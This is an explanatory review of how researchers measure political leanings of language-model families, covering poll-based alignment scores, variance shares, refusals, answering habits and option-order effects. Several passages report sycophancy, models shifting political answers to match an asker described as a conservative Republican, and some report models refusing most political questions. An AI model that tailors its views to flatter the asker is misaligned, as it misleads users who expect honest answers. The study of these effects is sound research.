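# Stable opinion signatures that distinguish one model family from another

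## What an opinion signature is and how one would be recognised

Large language models are the programs, trained on large amounts of text, behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. When people ask these models about taxes, abortion or the merits of a candidate, the answers often favour one side, and the side sometimes depends on which company built the model. An opinion signature is a pattern of such preferences that distinguishes one developer's models from other developers' models. These signatures have some practical importance because people now ask chatbots political questions. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the pollsters asked.

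In October 2026 the research team Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 US races and told them to name one candidate. According to figures that the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) compiled from the team's public data for *AI也有政黨傾向？*, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in about 97% of the answers that named a major-party candidate, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in about 92%. Each model also refused in more than a fifth of its answers. Even a contrast this wide doesn't establish a signature by itself, because Convovo tested only one model from each company, in one language, with one style of question and with web search switched on.

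### Terms and conditions

A model family is all the sizes and versions in one developer's line of models, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini or Grok. A model's opinion is a tendency to favour one side of a dispute in its outputs, whether or not the model believes anything. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an early study that put opinion-poll questions to models, used "LM opinions" as a similar shorthand and explicitly did not credit the models with views of their own.

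A lean is the direction of a model's opinions on a stated scale, such as left to right. The scale matters because a model can lean different ways on different subjects. Santurkar and colleagues found that models with generally liberal answers gave conservative answers on religion.

A pattern of opinions counts as a signature if it differs between model families, is stable, and lies in the content of the answers rather than their style.

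Two model families have different opinion signatures only if models from the same developer resemble one another more than they resemble a competitor's. Checking this requires several models per developer. Convovo's numbers cover one model per company, so they can't show whether Grok 4.7 is closer to an earlier Grok than to GPT-6.1 Sol. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) covers several models per developer and maps them by their answers to questions about moral values, using the two directions in which those answers vary most. Models from the same provider tend to land close together on this map, and the OpenAI models released after GPT-3.5 Turbo form the clearest cluster.

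Stability means at least that the pattern reappears when someone repeats or rewords the question. This is hard to satisfy because the prompt's wording, its language, the answer format and the method used to get an answer can all change a model's measured political position, according to *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026). The asker's apparent identity also matters. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) kept the questions and answer options the same and changed only the description of the asker. The answers differed substantially when the asker was explicitly described as a conservative Republican.

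A position can move and still belong to a signature, as long as the difference between families persists when both face the same conditions. If a change of language pushed every model the same distance to the right, the families would stay as far apart as before. Some of the movement does seem to be common to all models. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages, and compared each model's pattern of shifts with the average pattern of the other ten. The mean correlation was 0.61, which is substantial but leaves a good deal of movement that is either specific to single models or just noise.

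The condition about content rules out two things that are easily mistaken for opinions. The first is style. A reader may recognise a family by its sentence length, formatting or frequent phrases without learning anything about the opinions it expresses on immigration. The second is a response habit, such as agreeing with most statements. A model with this habit will look left-wing on a questionnaire full of left-wing statements and right-wing on one full of right-wing statements. Being able to tell models apart therefore doesn't show that their opinions alone are enough to distinguish them.

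In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) asked 18 models from six developers to fill in the blank in short passages, choosing from five options that ran from one end of a scale to the other. On 14 of the 18 scales, one end was a defined fault, such as sycophancy (deferring to the user) or false balance (treating two sides as equal when the evidence isn't). The other four scales, including one on economic inequality and one on the conduct of the Trump presidency, had no correct end.

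Developers ranked in much the same order on each fault. Anthropic's models had the lowest or second-lowest average on 13 of the 14 faults, and Meta's had the highest on ten. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 to 1, was 0.527 for the faults. It was 0.289 for the three opinion scales on which Bosnjakovic had complete rankings, which is indistinguishable from chance. Bosnjakovic concludes that developers differ reliably in how well their models resist faults but do not differ consistently in ideological lean.

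The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Three random rankings would produce a W of one third on average, so a test with three scales has very little power to detect agreement. More importantly, a family can have an opinion signature without holding the same rank on every subject. A family that was the most optimistic about AI but only middling on economic inequality, release after release, would be distinctive. On the individual opinion scales, five of 15 pairs of developers differed meaningfully in their outlook on the future of humans and AI, while none of ten pairs did on the Trump presidency.

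### Where a position can enter a deployed chatbot

A chatbot app consists of a model and several layers around it, and a position the chatbot takes can come from the model or from any of those layers.

The developer first pretrains a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across a very large corpus. The resulting base model continues text and has no fixed role as an assistant. The opinions it leans towards depend on which kinds of opinion its training text makes likely in a given context.

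Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, people's ratings of answers or written principles. This can change its opinions as well as its style. Santurkar and colleagues found that tuning on human feedback changed which groups of Americans a model's answers matched best, shifting the match towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. But *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which measures bias towards politicians, countries and companies, finds the same qualitative patterns in models without instruction tuning. The tuned models were only slightly less biased on average.

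The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer, or a company that builds a product on the model, places before the user's message. It changes the answers without changing the trained model. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual system prompt with a 70- to 250-word description of an ideological character, then gave seven leading models a political questionnaire. The answers followed the character very closely, so a company could give its chatbot a political position with one paragraph and no training.

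With web search, a model sends queries to a search engine, and software adds the retrieved pages to the text the model uses to write its answer. In the midterm test, Grok often cited conservative sources, while OpenAI's model leaned on Wikipedia and on outlets that have content partnerships with OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). The retrieved pages may have supplied Grok's Republican preference, or they may only have given it enough information to choose. The model also writes its own search queries, so a lean from training could affect which pages come back.

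Many apps also store information from the user's earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 Americans ask election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts with memory on and with memory off. Memory moved the answers towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a small shift that differed from user to user.

Most researchers use an API, which lets software send text to a model and get text back. An API test with no system prompt and no search measures the combined effect of pretraining and post-training, so researchers can't tell from it which of the two produced a lean. To isolate pretraining they need the base model, which developers of the leading closed models rarely release. If they switch on search, the results reflect its effect too. API tests normally exclude the consumer app's system prompt and the app's memory of the user, which is one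 reason why API and app results can conflict. The ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer the question that the same companies' models had answered through the API.

An API test measures the model as the provider chooses to serve it that day, which may include instructions the tester can't see. Convovo added no system prompt of its own, yet 林 reports that each request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (fragments of text) that the team could neither read nor remove. These may have been harmless technical instructions for the search tool, but nobody outside Grok's developer can tell. "Family" in such a test is therefore a label for everything the developer did, from choosing the training text to adding hidden instructions.

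### How much of the variation belongs to the family

A common way to express how far families differ is the share of variance explained, written η² and pronounced "eta squared". Variance here means the spread of scores around their average. The measure asks how much of that spread lies between the families and how much lies among the members of each:

η² = (between-family sum of squares) ÷ (total sum of squares)

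Suppose researchers score six models on a scale from 0 (left) to 5 (right). The three models in family A score 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and the three in family B score 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2. The family averages are 2 and 3, and the overall average is 2.5. Each family average is 0.5 from the overall average, so the between-family sum, with one term per model, is 6 × 0.5² = 1.5. Within each family, the squared distances from the family average are 0.04, 0 and 0.04, so the within-family sum for both families is 0.16. The two sums total 1.66, and η² is 1.5 ÷ 1.66, or about 0.90.

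If the models in family B instead score 2, 3 and 4, their average is still 3 and the between-family sum is still 1.5. But their squared distances from that average are now 1, 0 and 1, so the total rises to 3.58 and η² drops to about 0.42. The family averages are as far apart as before, but family now predicts a model's score less well, and one member of B has the same score as the middle member of A.

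Real families can look like the second case. On false balance, where a higher score is worse, Bosnjakovic gives averages of 1.40, 1.41 and 1.45 for three Anthropic models, and 1.34, 1.44 and 2.23 for three Meta models. Meta's average is higher, at 1.67 against 1.42, but only because of one small model. Without it, Meta's average would be 1.39, slightly better than Anthropic's, and the best Meta model does better than every Anthropic one. Because Meta's scores are so widely spread, η² for the six numbers is only about 0.16. Randomly splitting six models into two groups of three would give an average η² of 0.20. With few models per family, even a respectable-looking η² can mean little.

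Many studies report how much of the variance in scores the individual model explains, but this figure can be high even when families don't differ. Suppose the members of family A score 1, 2 and 3, the members of family B also score 1, 2 and 3, and every model repeats its score exactly under each rewording. Model identity then explains all of the variance and family explains none. One audit of 26 models found that model identity accounted for more than 90% of the variance across differently worded prompts. That is good evidence that each model has a steady position of its own, but it doesn't show whether models from the same developer share a position.

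The share also depends on what the researchers chose to vary. Bućan and colleagues found that model identity explained under 3% of the variance on their economic and social scales, while the character in the system prompt explained about 88% and 93%. They point out that this doesn't contradict the audit of 26 models, because the audit changed the wording and kept the character fixed, while they did the opposite. In the first example above, if one prompt lowered all six models' scores by 1 and another raised them by 1, the families would be exactly as far apart under each prompt as before, but the added variance would reduce the family's share from 0.90 to about 0.20. Similarly, Amayuelas and colleagues found that the prompting language explains roughly five times as much systematic variance as the choice of model, but that ratio is specific to their 16 languages and 11 models, and a different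 selection of either would change it.

Finally, η² has no units, so it doesn't measure how large a difference is. If family A scored 1.98, 2.00 and 2.02 and family B scored 2.08, 2.10 and 2.12, the share would again be 0.90, even though few users would notice a gap of a tenth of a point. Statistical significance doesn't help much. Bosnjakovic had several hundred answers per developer, enough for a tenth of a point on a five-point scale to count as significant, and therefore also required the gap to be at least 0.2 standard deviations. Some gaps were even smaller. On the tendency to put smoothing over a conflict ahead of the truth, the averages of five developers all lay between 2.22 and 2.29.

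## How surveys turn a model's answers into an opinion score

Most numerical claims about a model's politics start from a questionnaire written for people. Researchers ask the model the questions, measure how its answers are distributed across the options, and compare the result with a human group's answers or a fixed scale. The best-documented example is OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built in 2023. Later studies reuse its questions and scoring.

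### From a poll question to a probability

OpinionQA contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. The subjects include guns, privacy, race, gender and trust in science. About 2,500 to 10,000 Americans answered each poll. Because Pew records their demographics, Santurkar and colleagues could calculate how 60 groups, such as Democrats, Mormons, widowed people and people earning under $30,000, answered each question.

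The model receives the question and a list of lettered options. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so the researchers read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" instead of having the model write an answer. Suppose these are 0.42, 0.12, 0.06 and 0, and the other 0.40 belongs to tokens that aren't answers. The researchers discard the 0.40 and divide each of the four probabilities by their sum, 0.60, which gives 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. For some of the models, the answer letters held only about 30% of the probability on average, so about 70% was discarded.

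Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked each question ten times. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) uses a third method, which is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option. This measures something different, because a model could correctly predict that Americans split evenly on a question and still pick the same side every time someone asks it to choose.

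### The alignment formula

Santurkar and colleagues wanted a measure that respects the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always picks "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that always picks "not at all", although neither ever gives the group's answer. They chose the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the probability moved times the number of steps it moves. The score is then:

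similarity on one question = 1 − (Wasserstein distance ÷ (N − 1))

alignment = the average similarity over all questions

N is the number of answer options, excluding refusal. The largest possible distance is N − 1, which occurs when one distribution puts all its weight on the first option and the other puts all its weight on the last. Alignment therefore runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

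The model above has probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, while a group that splits evenly has 0.25 on each option. For ordered options, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shortcut, which is to add up the gaps between the two sets of running totals.

| | Up to A | Up to B | Up to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Group | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Gap | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

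The gaps add up to 1.10. Dividing by 3 gives about 0.37, so the similarity is about 0.63.

The score depends on both the direction and the spread of the answers. Suppose the shares of a group choosing options A to D are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that always picks A, the group's most common answer, has a distance of 1.0 and a similarity of 0.67. A model that picks each option equally often has a distance of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.83. A low score can therefore mean that a model's answers lean in a different direction from the group's or that they are too concentrated. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* separates these two causes by also comparing the averages and the spreads.

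The formula also assumes that the answer options have an order, but many sets of options don't. Merzlyakova and colleagues judge that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets are properly ordered. Santurkar and colleagues place the last option in the middle of the scale when it is something like "neither". *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) keeps the Wasserstein distance for ordered options and uses a measure that ignores order for the rest.

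### What OpinionQA found in 2023

Santurkar and colleagues define three quantities with this score:

- Representativeness is the alignment between a model's default answers and those of the US public, or of one group. "Default" means that the prompt contains only the question.
- Steerability is the alignment with a group when the prompt tells the model to answer as a member of it. The researchers tried three such prompts and kept the best result for each question, which is generous to the model.
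- Consistency is the share of topics on which the group that a model matches best is also the group it matches best overall.

The nine models tested came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and have all been superseded, so the results are historical. Each of the 60 demographic groups was closer in opinion to the US public as a whole than any of the models was. For most models, the gap with the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

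The shift after human-feedback tuning is visible in the scores by ideology. OpenAI's base model davinci matched very conservative Americans and liberals almost equally, with alignment scores of 0.772 and 0.774. The tuned model text-davinci-003 scored lower with both groups, at 0.661 and 0.721, and the drop was about twice as large for the very conservative. Overconfidence probably explains much of the general drop, because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which exaggerates his support even among Democrats.

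This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because text-davinci-003 was built on a different base model. AI21's tuned model also stayed fairly close to its base models, so the shift may come more from how OpenAI tuned its model than from tuning in general. Santurkar and colleagues note that the liberal, educated groups resemble the workers OpenAI had said it hired to rate answers, but they couldn't check who rated the answers for these particular models.

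All nine models reflected some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Steering helped most models slightly, but by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. Consistency was low, ranging from 0.39 to 0.62, although the measure penalizes models like davinci that match several groups almost equally well. For these models, tiny differences decide which group matches best on each topic.

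The left lean also appears in newer models. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* applied the same distance measure to six of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the 293 Pew questions that divided the parties most, each model was closer to Democrats 75% to 82% of the time.

### Other instruments

Researchers can use international surveys to compare a model with countries instead of demographic groups. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) took 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs around the world. They scored the similarity between the model's answers and each country's with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two distributions option by option and ignores the order of the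 options. The one model they tested, from Anthropic, gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

Political inventories place a model on a map instead of measuring whom it resembles. The most popular is the Political Compass Test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as having 62 statements and two axes, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian). Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, object that its makers have published little about how they developed or tested the statements, one of which is about astrology. *Navigating the digital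 spectrum* points out that a position near the centre is also ambiguous, because a model that ignores the content of the statements ends up there too when researchers shuffle the options.

Voting on a real motion is closer to making a decision than answering a survey question is. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote for or against thousands of Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliamentary motions and calculated how often each model agreed with each party. They also used political scientists' ratings of the parties to estimate where experts would place a party that voted like each model.

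Writing tasks are closest to what users do. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined 3,916 templates taken from real requests, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. A separate language model then sorted each response on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely critical, giving a distribution of stances for each issue. This distribution depends on the sorting model, which often confused "only" with "mostly" favourable but almost never mistook a favourable text for a critical one.

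These instruments could produce very different results for the same model on a topic such as abortion. The answers below are invented, but the last is based on Röttger and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o-mini rarely wrote anything but neutral texts on the ethics of abortion.

| Instrument | Question | Answer | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US poll | Should abortion be allowed in some situations or in none? | Some | Close to every group in which most people say "some", possibly including both parties |
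| International survey | Is abortion morally acceptable, unacceptable, not a moral issue, or does it depend? | It depends | Far from countries where most people give a definite answer |
| Political inventory | Should abortion always be illegal? | Strongly disagree | Libertarian |
| Real vote | Should parliament extend the time limit by six weeks? | Against | Agrees with conservative parties |
| Writing task | Write a blog post about the ethics of abortion | A balanced post | Neutral |

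A person could give all five answers without contradicting themselves. The scores differ because the questions differ.

Faulborn and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave answers on welfare that scored in opposite political directions. The model agreed with the Political Compass statement that people who can work but refuse to shouldn't expect society's support, which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with the World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as left-wing.

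For opinion signatures, it matters more whether changing the questionnaire changes the order of the models. Faulborn and colleagues ranked 11 models on both questionnaires and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.71 for economic questions and 0.60 for cultural ones. If there are no ties, 0.60 means that one in five pairs of models is in the opposite order on the second questionnaire.

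The disagreement can be greater. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested the same eight leading models on a Swiss election questionnaire and 48 real Swiss referendums. The models were closest to the left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but most were closest to the centre on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its direction on the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link. One possible reason for the shift towards the centre is that left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that tends to reject specific proposals of any kind will look less left-wing on referendums.

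Asking the same questions in a different format can change how models rank. Merzlyakova and colleagues rewrote 158 OpinionQA items on gender as rating scales and as open questions. Of three small models, Mistral-7B was the closest to the US public on multiple-choice and open questions but the furthest on rating scales. The scoring probably contributed, because a model can partly agree with several options on a rating scale but has to pick one in multiple choice, so the ratings produce a flatter distribution.

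### How refusals enter the score

A model may also decline to answer, and researchers have to decide how to count that. Suppose answers are scored from 0 (left) to 100 (right), and a model refuses 40 out of 100 questions and gives the left-wing answer to the other 60. If the researchers drop the refusals, the model scores 0. If they count each refusal as a neutral 50, it scores 20. If they treat refusal as a separate answer, they report 60% left and 40% refused instead of a single score.

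Published studies use all of these methods. Santurkar and colleagues drop refusals from the alignment score and report them separately. Pew's respondents refused about 1.5% of the time and OpenAI's larger tuned models between 2% and 4%, while the base models put 13% to 21% of their probability on the refusal option. The base models' higher figures may come from spreading probability over all the answer letters, including the one for "refused", rather than from reluctance to answer. Röttger and colleagues give refusals their own category.

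Barmettler replaced unusable questionnaire answers with the neutral midpoint and excluded models that refused more than a quarter of the questions. The refusal limit excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 84%. Gemini also dropped out of the main referendum analysis because it refused 98% of the short German questions. It refused only 13% when given the full official booklet. A strict refusal rule can therefore remove a developer's leading model from a comparison even though the model would have answered a longer prompt.

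### Resemblance to people and difference between models

Two models can have the same survey score and still differ from each other, because the score measures only how closely each model resembles a group of people. In the worked example, the model with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 had a similarity of 0.63 with the evenly split group. A model with the reverse pattern, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, has the same similarity with that group. But the two models lean in opposite directions, and their similarity with each other is only 0.27.

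Two models can also match Democrats equally often but on different questions. To look for a signature, researchers have to compare the models with each other, question by question. They can use the same formula, with a second model in place of the human group.

When Barmettler compared 19 leading models from different families on the Swiss questionnaire, their average agreement with one another was 92.3%, higher than the 88.6% among politicians of the same party. The families could still differ consistently, because Barmettler's agreement score squares the differences between answers, so small differences barely lower it. Two models that were 28 points apart on every question, on a scale from 0 to 100, would still agree by about 92%, even though that gap is slightly larger than the step from "yes" to "rather yes".

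A more basic doubt is whether questionnaires written for people work on models at all. A few dozen answers to a political questionnaire can indicate a person's general outlook because people's answers tend to be consistent with one another. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) treat it as an open question whether such a trait means the same thing in a model. They also warn that a model may have seen the test items during training and may be repeating answers it remembers. A score can still describe how a model answers a particular questionnaire, but researchers have to test separately whether it predicts what the model will write elsewhere.

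## Telling an opinion from an answering habit

A response bias is a habit of answering in one direction whatever the question says. The best-known human example is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of the effect. A questionnaire made up mostly of statements from one side makes this habit look like an opinion. GPT-3.5 agreed with both a right-wing and a left-wing statement about welfare, which may reflect such a habit, since a model that agrees with everything would do the same.

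The Political Compass Test is lopsided in this way. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* counts 36 right-wing statements, 20 left-wing ones and six that are neither. The paper scores answers from −2 (left) to +2 (right), with "agree" worth one point in the statement's direction. A model that always answered "agree" would therefore score (36 − 20) ÷ 62, or +0.26, and look slightly right-wing, while one that always answered "strongly disagree" would score −0.52.

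The six models in that study scored between −1.23 and −0.42. A habit of agreeing can't explain these negative scores, because it would make them more positive. A habit of disagreeing could explain Llama 4 Maverick's −0.42, but not the other five scores, which were all −1.10 or lower.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* worked out the test's scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. Agreeing moves the economic score left on half of the 18 economic statements and right on the other half. But agreeing moves the social score in one direction on 31 of the 43 social statements, so an answering habit distorts the social score much more than the economic one.

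*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), an early test on Pew questions, found that models react to changes in wording, but generally not as people do. Braun gave five models questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid. In English, rewording a choice between two labels as a yes/no question made the models choose the answer equivalent to "no" 31% to 203% more often. Four of the five also favoured "no" when the question began "Do you disagree", although "no" now meant the opposite. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

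Newer models still have such habits, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), but some lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". On a lopsided questionnaire, two models with opposite habits would appear to have opposite opinions.

### The order and labels of the options

Another habit is favouring a particular letter or position in multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models and shuffled the answer options. Averaged over all the orders, a model that responds only to content should pick each letter equally often, which is 50% of the time when there are two options. Every model deviated substantially from this, and small models deviated most.

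After this averaging, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, whatever the question. Tuned models' answers varied more, but even GPT-4's were closer to a uniform spread than to the US population's answers on 19 of the 25 questions.

This matters for the OpinionQA results, because a model that answers at random will seem to match whichever group's answers are most evenly spread. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models best matched people who were moderate, on low incomes, or Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' answers are the most evenly spread within their categories. The answers of over-65s and widowed people, whom the models matched poorly, are the least evenly spread.

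The census questions are a harsh test because, for some of them, such as whether the respondent has given birth in the past year, an even split is arguably the right answer for a model. But the same link between alignment and evenness appeared when the researchers repeated the analysis on opinion surveys, including OpinionQA's. These results are dated, since the newest models tested were GPT-4 and Llama 3.

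More capable models respond more to a statement's content. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reversed the order of the options, their labels, or both, and then counted how often a model preferred a left-libertarian answer. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, preferred one on 50% of statements, the rate expected by chance, compared with about 70% for the 27B version.

Order effects are mostly small in the recent models that *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) covers. In 83% of model-question pairs, the answer was the same in all 33 repetitions, 12 of which used the reverse order. The exception was GPT-5 mini, which favoured the last option by up to 23 percentage points on yes/no questions but the first option by 16 points when it restated its answer freely.

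Listing the answer options in a fixed order biases each model's answers in its own consistent way, which can look like a stable opinion. Telling the model that the order is random doesn't remove this bias, and neither does having it reason before answering. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, therefore concludes that shuffling the options is the only workable remedy for models that return just text through an API.

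### A formula for separating trait from bias

Shuffling doesn't stop a model from agreeing with everything, because the model can find the word "agree" wherever it stands. Researchers also need reversed statements. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe each answer as a sum:

answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

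The trait is the respondent's real position on the scale, and the bias is the habit of answering towards one end. Keying is +1 for a forward statement, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse statement, where agreement indicates less. If the trait were support for redistribution, "the government should reduce income differences" would be a forward statement and "income differences are none of the government's business" a reverse one.

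Averaging over many statements removes most of the noise. Putting +1 and −1 into the formula then gives:

forward average = trait + bias

reverse average = (2 × midpoint) − trait + bias

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

trait = midpoint + (forward average − reverse average) ÷ 2

bias = (forward average + reverse average) ÷ 2 − midpoint

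Suppose a model answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, and averages 4.0 on the forward statements and 3.6 on the reverse ones. Its trait is 3 + (4.0 − 3.6) ÷ 2 = 3.2, and its bias is (4.0 + 3.6) ÷ 2 − 3 = 0.8. The model is almost neutral on redistribution but tends to agree with statements whichever way they are worded. It would have looked like a clear supporter, at 4.0, on a questionnaire with only forward statements, and like a mild opponent, at 6 − 3.6 = 2.4, on one with only reverse statements.

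Across a group of respondents, the correlation between forward and reverse averages shows whether they differ mainly in the trait or in bias. It is negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, and positive if they differ mainly in bias, because both averages rise and fall together. Ignoring noise, the share of variance due to bias is (1 + correlation) ÷ 2.

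Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-statement personality questionnaire, with each statement in a fresh conversation, and compared them with 20,993 people. On neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 for people and +0.68 for models, so the bias share was 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five personality traits, bias explained 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Five models answered every statement with the same number, but leaving them out lowers the models' range only to about 78% to 87%.

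This bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. Researchers often check reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when answers to different items rise and fall together. Meyer and colleagues calculated it for 29 instruments, 24 of them measuring risk-taking. Alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse items, which would normally count as very good, but around zero or below on balanced ones. Consistent answers therefore don't prove that a model has an opinion. A steady answering habit could also contribute to results like those of the 26-model audit, in which each model kept its position when the wording changed.

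Bias was weaker in the ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. Its average size was 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the 46 open-weight models (those anyone can download) and 0.09 for the average person. Ten models are too few for a firm comparison, but the figure of 81% to 90% may overstate the problem for proprietary models, which are the kind most people use.

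It also can't be applied to politics, because the instruments covered only personality and risk. Many personality statements, such as "I like to go to parties", describe a life that a model doesn't have, so the model may answer from habit. Political questions give a model much more to respond to. The strongly left-wing scores on the Political Compass Test run against the test's built-in tilt, which suggests that the content of its statements does affect the answers.

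### What remains after bias is removed

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for differences that a general habit can't produce. Text classifiers can already identify models with high accuracy, but mostly by their style. Kriegmair and Wulff instead had ten open-weight models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, including how positive, exciting, funny or masculine each word is. Each model rated each word five times per scale, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. They then split the variance into four parts:

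rating = overall average + consensus + bias + idiosyncrasy + noise

Consensus is how far the models together rate a word above or below the average word. Bias is how far one model's ratings are generally above or below those of the other models. Idiosyncrasy is what is left for a particular model and word after these two, provided that it recurs in repeated runs, and noise is whatever changes from run to run. (Kriegmair and Wulff call the consensus "trait", which is not what Meyer and colleagues mean by the word.)

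In a simple example, two models rate how strongly "tradition" and "spoon" relate to morality. Model A's ratings are 5 and 2, and model B's are 3 and 2. The overall average is 3, and the average for "tradition" is 4, so the consensus on that word is +1. Model A's average is 3.5, so its bias is +0.5. A's predicted rating for "tradition" is therefore 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5. Its actual rating is 5, so its idiosyncrasy on that word is +0.5.

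On average, idiosyncrasy made up 16.9% of the variance, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. To check that the method wasn't creating these differences, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data without any idiosyncrasy and analysed them the same way. The share attributed to idiosyncrasy in those data was always below 0.033%.

They also tested whether a model's deviations on different scales were related. They predicted each model's deviations on one scale from its own deviations on the other 13, and then from each of the other models' deviations on those 13. Averaged over the scales, a model's own deviations explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much of the variance as the other models' did. With the raw ratings, the ratio was only 1.16 to 1.49, so removing consensus and bias made the models easier to tell apart.

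Bias was also substantial on the morality scale, the only scale that asked for agreement with a statement. The statement was that the model connects the word with morality or with other things that guide its behaviour. A model that tends to agree will rate many words as moral, but a model might also do so because it really connects more words with morality. Without a reversed statement, the analysis counts both as bias. Large differences between models on a moral questionnaire without reversed statements are ambiguous for the same reason.

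### Why the two results are compatible

The 81% to 90% is a share of the differences between models' average answers on a broad trait, while the 16.9% is a share of all the variance in individual ratings, including differences between words and random noise.

Averages also hide a model's distinctive reactions to individual statements. Meyer and colleagues' formula treats these reactions as noise, much of which cancels out over dozens of statements, whereas Kriegmair and Wulff measure them. Two models could therefore differ very little in overall extraversion or left-right position and still differ reliably on particular items. This suggests that a profile across many issues may distinguish models better than a single left-right score.

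Neither study shows that models in the same family share such a profile. Meyer and colleagues treat every model as a separate respondent. Kriegmair and Wulff study ten models, with only two pairs from the same developer (one from Alibaba and one from OpenAI), and don't report whether the models in each pair resemble each other. Their evidence, which comes from single words, is that individual models differ from one another.

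### What a political questionnaire would need

To pass both tests, a political questionnaire would need equally many statements from each side on every issue. Balance across the whole questionnaire isn't enough, because an answering habit could still create an apparent opinion on immigration and an opposite one on tax.

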